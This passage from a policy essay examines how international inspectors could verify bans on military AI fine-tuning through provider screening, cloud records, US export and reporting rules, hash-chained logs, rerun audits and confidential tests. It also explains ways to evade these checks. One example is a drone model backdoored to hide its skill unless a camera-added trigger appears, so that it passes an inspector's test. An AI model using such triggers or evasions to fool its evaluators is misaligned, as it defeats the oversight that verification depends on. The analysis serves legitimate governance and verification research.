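| Stayed, and the check caught them | 5 or 6 |

In this example, screening stops eight or nine projects out of 100 and delays the start of 27 others. If everyone left and nobody gave up, it would stop none, as the skeptic predicts. If nobody left, it would still catch only 22. So even in the best case, more than three quarters of the projects go ahead, mainly because 60 of them were never on a hosted service. Those 60 matter more than displacement, which gets most of the attention in this argument.

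The 56 percent is also generous, because it measures how often the check detects lost safeguards rather than forbidden skills. At a detection rate of 20 percent, the check would catch two of the ten that stayed.

Whether the skeptic's fourth step holds depends on the prohibited use. Screening mostly stops people who are careless, hurried or short of skill. The claim that it stops "nobody who matters" is false for uses where a small group can do great harm, such as a model that helps to make a pathogen, because stopping five or ten amateurs may be worth a great deal. The claim is close to the truth for a targeting model for attack drones, because the actors that matter are armies and their suppliers, and they are mostly among the 60.

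Actors who move away from hosted fine-tuning may leave records behind. A refused job leaves a date, an account, a reason for the refusal and, at some providers, the file. If the customer then rents GPUs, the rental company has a record of the account and payment. Buying a server creates records of an order, a delivery and sometimes an export license. Each record would be unremarkable alone, and an honest customer whose file on threat detection failed the check would leave the same ones. They are useful only to someone who can combine them and already has a reason to look.

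Screening also drives away honest customers. Ayala's organization needed violent text to train its classifier and couldn't tune the model it wanted on Azure. If it gave up on Azure and rented a GPU, Microsoft could no longer see a harmless job. A provider that adds a check for fire-control dialogues will lose the video-game studio, and one that passes customers' files to an inspector may lose its hospitals and law firms. Each departure reduces the hosted services' share of all fine-tuning and makes leaving less suspicious. OpenAI's closure has the same effect on a larger scale, since from January thousands of businesses will have an innocent reason to train elsewhere.

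## From a provider's records to an inspector's knowledge

Even when a fine-tuning job stays on a hosted service, an inspector can learn of it only if information about it leaves the company. Suppose an artillery unit uploads its 3,000 fire-control dialogues to a service in its own country. A treaty forbids such training, and an inspector from another country that signed it is checking for violations. The service must still have the file, or at least a note of its contents, when somebody asks. It must also have a duty or a reason to report the job, and permission to do so. The inspector's government must then believe the report.

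Any of these steps can fail. As of December 2026, American law doesn't generally require fine-tuning services to report suspicious jobs, and no provider appears to report to an international inspector. New laws could fix much of this for private customers who break the rule, but they would do little about the artillery unit, because its own government can decide what the provider discloses.

### Cloud companies as intermediaries

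Lennart Heim and seven co-authors made the best-known proposal for using cloud companies in this way, in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They took the idea from industries where private companies already help to enforce the law. Airlines keep records on passengers, check their identities and refuse to let some of them board. Banks do much the same to stop money laundering. Heim and his co-authors want cloud companies to take on four jobs:

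- protect customers' models and data from theft
- keep records of who uses how much computing power
- verify customers' identities and the general kind of work they do
- cut off customers who break the rules

They treat reporting as a separate matter. In many cases, a company would hand over its records only if it found a violation or received a legal demand, such as a warrant. For very large training runs, regulators might require a report every time.

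The proposal wasn't designed for fine-tuning. It targets customers whose projects cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars and deliberately excludes smaller ones. It also excludes services that offer ready-made models, although a footnote says the same measures could help a government that wanted to regulate them.

Still, a fine-tuning service could verify its customers' activity better than the companies considered in the proposal, because it already has the training data.

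Checking identities would be harder. A cloud company can afford to investigate the owners of a customer that spends $50 million. If the same investigation took an employee one hour at $50, it would cost ten times as much as Stanford's $5 job.

Recent work on verifying international agreements also focuses on large projects, but it mentions fine-tuning. Baker and colleagues observe that a government may need to know a model's history as well as its behavior. If a model is easy to misuse, someone may have fine-tuned its safeguards away, or the safeguards may have been weak from the start. A hosted service could often tell quickly which happened by comparing the tuned model with the base model.

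Baker and colleagues also point out that testing publicly available AI products would miss systems that aren't public, such as those used for cyberattacks. A targeting model on a drone is another example. An inspector would have to learn about it from its training or from someone who had seen it.

### Keeping the record

Many customers can delete their training files as soon as a job ends, and a provider can't report what it no longer has. A law could require providers to keep every file for five years. Storage would cost little, since 3,000 short dialogues take up a few megabytes. But providers would hold years of claims files, medical notes and source code that their customers wanted to delete, and a single break-in could expose all of it.

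A short job record would be a better compromise. It could contain the account, the date, the base model, the training method, the result of any automatic check, and separate hashes of the training file and the tuned model. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file by a standard formula. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash.

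If a whistleblower later gave the inspector a copy of the fire-control dialogues, a matching hash would show that the unit had uploaded exactly that file. Without a copy, the inspector can't learn anything about the content from the hash, so the inspector and the provider must agree in advance on what the automatic check looks for. The short records of old jobs won't help much if a government starts to worry about a new kind of weapon two years later.

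### Reporting duties in American law

A provider that reports a customer risks losing that customer and worrying the others, so it is unlikely to report much without a legal duty. American law already requires companies to report child sexual abuse material. For AI training, the government and Congress have so far concentrated on foreign customers, especially Chinese ones:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | GPU rental | Hosted fine-tuning |
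|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-identification rule, proposed in January 2024 | Apparently neither final nor withdrawn | Would cover foreign customers | Probably not covered directly |
| Export-control guidance, May 2025 | Apparently still current | Covered if the company knows of certain military uses | Probably covered on the same condition |
| Rule on remote access to chips, November 2026 | In force | Covers large data centers abroad that serve Chinese and certain other companies | Covered only if the service runs in such a data center |
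| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House; apparently no Senate vote | Would allow new restrictions | Unclear |
| Cloud Security Act | Introduced in June 2026; no sign that it has passed | Would allow voluntary reports | Depends on how the bill defines a cloud provider |

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal comes closest to what Heim and his co-authors had in mind. It would make American cloud infrastructure companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers and report large AI training runs, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* explains that each company would need a written program for identifying customers. The department took comments until April 29, 2024, but doesn't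 appear to have issued a final rule. The reporting requirement was meant to carry out an executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Even a final rule might not cover fine-tuning services. It would apply to "infrastructure as a service", the industry's term for renting out machines on which customers run their own software, a description that fits GPU rental much better than hosted fine-tuning. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expected cloud software companies that rely on such infrastructure to be less immediately affected. A company that rents GPUs to a foreign fine-tuning service would therefore have to identify that service, but nobody would have to identify the people who upload data to it.

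**The 2025 guidance** comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the Commerce Department. BIS (2025) warned that companies may need a license if they know their chips or services will help train AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning covers training for organizations headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

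One of its clauses applies to an American who provides "any 'support'" or performs any contract or service for such training. That probably covers hosted fine-tuning, because the provider runs the training. BIS defines training as feeding "large quantities of data" into a model to improve its performance, and sets no minimum amount of computing power. Suppose the Chinese researchers who built ChatBIT had sent their 100,000 records of military dialogue to an American service after May 2025. If the company had known that ChatBIT was partly for gathering intelligence, it would have had good reason to apply for a license.

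The contractor's drone model is a less certain case. It isn't a weapon of mass destruction, its use may not count as military intelligence, and 2,000 pictures may not be a large quantity of data. If the contractor is in a country outside the group, the guidance doesn't apply.

The 2026 rule closes a gap in the export controls. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the cloud isn't an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia.

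Since November 19, suppliers have needed a license to send advanced chips to a data center abroad if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies from the embargoed countries or Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", at one data center or across several that work as one. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license, and BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027.

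The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. A B200 GPU performs about 4,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

4,500 × 8 = 36,000 units per GPU

12,000,000 / 36,000 ≈ 333 GPUs

The three-hour job described earlier needs one GPU. Changing every weight in Kimi K3.1 Pro takes about 250 GPUs, but even that would use only 9 million units. A data center could do either job without reaching the threshold if it did nothing else for such customers.

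The rule does improve records of who the customers are. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), data centers must investigate whether anyone in the embargoed countries or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. This would catch some front companies that could pass a check requiring only a valid email address and payment. A January 2026 Commerce Department rule, published in the Federal Register, also makes chip exports to China conditional on the buyer screening who gets remote access.

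Neither rule requires providers to report what customers train. The November rule does require a monthly report, but on chip shipments. That report accompanies an exemption that lets American companies receive chips in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, without a license (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

The bills in Congress might go further. In December 2025, the Office of Senator McCormick (2025) argued that BIS had no authority to require a license for remote training on American chips. The November rule avoids this problem by restricting the supply of chips to the data center. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House took up on January 12, 2026, would let BIS restrict the remote access itself (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

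The House passed the bill, but the Senate had not voted on it by July 30, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). There is no sign of a vote since then. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first, perhaps as part of the annual defense bill.

Whether the act would cover hosted fine-tuning depends on its definitions and on the restrictions BIS would have to write after it passed. The act defines remote access as a foreign person using a network to access an American-controlled item somewhere else. Someone who uploads a file to a fine-tuning service causes a distant GPU to run, but the provider's software operates it. The think tank IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly.

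### Why a duty to report can backfire

The 2025 guidance applies only to companies that know about a forbidden use, which gives them a reason not to check for one. A provider that never opens training files can truthfully say that it did not know what was in them.

BIS partly anticipates this. Its guidance forbids exporters from blinding themselves to avoid a license requirement, and the law firm Miller & Chevalier thinks the warning itself may let BIS treat infrastructure companies as having known about some violations. But it would be hard to call a design such as AWS's self-blinding, because locking out its own staff has the obvious innocent purpose of protecting customers.

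A duty to run a particular check would avoid the problem, because the provider would break the law by not looking. It could also produce too many reports. American banks file millions of suspicious-activity reports a year, partly because a bank is more likely to get into trouble for a missing report than for an unnecessary one. A fine-tuning provider would face the same incentive. In the earlier example, the AI auditor flagged 111 of 10,000 jobs, and only 11 of the flagged jobs were harmful. A provider that lowered its threshold to be safe would report many more harmless jobs to the authorities, each with a customer's name attached.

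The provider could instead send an immediate report only after a person had reviewed the flagged job, and publish the total number of flags without names. The inspector would learn less about each case but would see fewer false accusations. This would also give the provider's reviewers considerable power, since a reviewer who doesn't recognize military jargon would clear the job.

### Permission to disclose

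A provider that wants to report suspected misuse may not be sure it is allowed to. Two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act on June 26, 2026, to let cloud companies voluntarily report such misuse to the Commerce Department. Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) quotes one of them, Josh Gottheimer, as saying that companies need "legal clarity" to do this. The bill concerns reports to the American government, and reporting to a foreign inspector would raise harder questions.

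Military data could be the most useful evidence and also the hardest to share. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that American arms export rules require cloud companies that handle arms-related data to keep it away from foreign persons. If a file on artillery fire falls under these rules, a provider could commit a crime by sending it to a foreign inspector, even to report a treaty violation.

Governments can solve this by treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, chemical companies report certain activities to their own governments, which send declarations to an international organization in The Hague. Its inspectors visit plants to check the declarations. A treaty on AI could work similarly. Each country would change its law to let providers report to a national office and let inspectors check that office's work. Sharing a verdict instead of the file would make such a law easier to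 pass.

An inspector at a chemical plant can look at the pipes and take samples, but a training job leaves only data, which someone can delete or replace without any trace that a visitor would notice.

### When the army uses a provider at home

Suppose country A's army sends its fire-control dialogues to a provider in A. The provider can see the whole job and may know its purpose for certain, because the contract states it. An inspector from country B sees none of this. A's government can classify the contract, require security clearances for everyone who works on it, and make disclosure a crime. It can also send B a report that lists only harmless jobs.

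The provider might be honest and still unable to help. If it says nothing, B cannot tell whether it ever ran such a job.

The same provider would be a much better source on foreign customers. If B's army used it, A's government would have a strong reason to expose the violation. Providers' records are therefore most informative about customers that the provider's own government wants to catch. A treaty that relied on American companies would give the US government information about customers around the world, while other governments would learn almost nothing about the American military. Those governments might refuse to sign, or tell their own organizations to avoid American services.

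Heim and his co-authors recognize part of the problem. They consider international cooperation essential, because AI work could otherwise move to countries with weaker oversight, and they warn that oversight could make it harder for American companies to sell to foreign governments. But they leave the international legal questions to later research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is optimistic that states could verify many agreements if there is enough political will and the inspected countries participate to some extent. A government hiding its own military project would help as little as it could.

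National records are more credible when the government isn't the suspect. If a private company in A trains a model that the treaty forbids, A may want to stop it and show B that it has. A can give B the evidence, and B has little reason to think A invented a violation by one of its own companies. A large military project also involves more people once it uses an outside provider, and any of them could talk. That possibility is a deterrent, though it depends on a few people taking a considerable personal risk.

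### Logs that reveal tampering

B could at least make it harder for A to rewrite its records later. The provider could chain its job records together with hashes:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *record*ₙ)

H computes each new hash from the latest record and the previous hash. The provider can send B the latest *h* every evening without revealing anything about the jobs. If A later orders the provider to change Tuesday's record, every hash from Tuesday onward changes and no longer matches the one B has.

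In a variation, the provider arranges the hashes in a tree so that it can reveal one record without the others. For a log of a million jobs, the provider would show the inspector the record and about 20 hashes, enough to confirm that the record was in the log all along. Adding a random number to each record before hashing it keeps an inspector from checking guesses about the record's contents against its hash.

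Public logs of this kind already record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and major browsers rely on them to expose false certificates. No fine-tuning provider appears to keep such a log for an outside inspector, though building one would be simpler than most of the checks described earlier.

But a log protects only what someone has put into it, so the provider could leave out the army's job or record a harmless file in its place. To detect a missing job, B would need an independent measurement of how much work the GPUs did. Baker and colleagues discuss estimating this with analog sensors on the chips.

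That works better for large training runs. A data center with 1,000 GPUs has 720,000 GPU-hours available in a 30-day month. Even if the sensors were accurate to 1 percent, 7,200 GPU-hours could be missing without anyone noticing. The army needs only one three-hour job, and the missing hours would be enough for 2,400.

### Auditors and repeated training

An outside auditor could check whether the records are true. Security firms already review cloud companies' systems, as NCC Group did for AWS, but they usually work for the company and examine the systems' design. A treaty would need an auditor that examines actual fine-tuning jobs and that both A and B accept, and none exists today.

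An auditor could rerun the training job with the base model, training file and settings from the log, and check whether the result matches the tuned model the provider recorded. Repeating a leading model's original training would be extremely expensive, but the three-hour job costs about $15.

Suppose A's provider has swapped in false training files for 20 of its 10,000 jobs. The auditor picks 500 jobs at random, which would cost $7,500 if they were all of that size. Each false record has a 5 percent chance of being in the sample, so the chance of finding at least one is roughly

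1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

This would discourage a provider from routinely falsifying records, but if only one record were false, the chance of catching it would be 5 percent. To be certain, the auditor would have to repeat all 10,000 jobs for about $150,000, which is expensive for one provider but trivial for a government.

The results might not match exactly even if the provider were honest, because GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which produces slightly different rounding errors. The auditor would have to accept a close match, or the provider would have to fix the order in advance and accept slower training. Baker and colleagues say a verification system has to deal with the repeatability of calculations, the storage of sensitive data and the detection of faked evidence.

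Repeating jobs also can't expose a consistent lie. If the provider logs a harmless file and the harmless model it produces but trains the army's model outside the log, every repeated job will match its record.

### Testing a model without revealing it

A might allow a test of the tuned model even if it refused to show anyone the data. Confidential computing could in principle protect both sides:

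1. A and B agree on a testing program and record its hash.
2. The provider loads the program and the tuned model into a protected area of a machine.
3. The hardware signs a report with the hashes of both, so B can check that the program is the agreed one and that the model is the one in the log.
4. B sends encrypted test questions that only the protected program can read.
5. The program releases a single word, such as "pass" or "fail".

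B could use the test with 1,000 aerial pictures described earlier. A wouldn't have to reveal how many armored vehicles its model had found, and B wouldn't have to show A which pictures it used.

Nobody appears to have built a test that one government could run on another's fine-tuned model, although most of the parts exist, including confidential GPU machines and one-word verdicts like Microsoft's.

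Trust in the hardware would be a serious obstacle. The signed report is only as reliable as the manufacturer that built the signing key into the chip. If the manufacturer is in A, B may suspect that A could force it to sign a false report. If it is in B, A may worry that the chip could secretly copy the army's model.

The army could also prepare its model for the test. It might train the model to miss tanks unless a certain pattern appears in the corner of the picture, then have the drone's camera add that pattern when the drone is in use. B's pictures wouldn't contain the pattern, so the model would look no better than the base model. B might notice the trick if it had the training file, but A agreed to the test because it didn't have to show the file.

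| Remedy | What exists | What an inspector would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log | Public logs of website certificates | A provider that keeps one for fine-tuning jobs, and proof that none are missing |
| Third-party audit | Security reviews of cloud companies | An auditor whom both governments accept, with access to jobs |
| Repeated training | Ordinary training software and GPUs | Honest inputs and a standard for how closely results must match |
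| Confidential test | Protected GPU machines and automatic safety tests | Tests for forbidden skills, and hardware that both governments trust |

All four require A to give inspectors access to its army's provider, or at least to that provider's signed records. A might agree if B accepted the same inspections. Even then, the agreement would cover only the providers A had declared, and the army could run its three-hour job on a GPU in a barracks.
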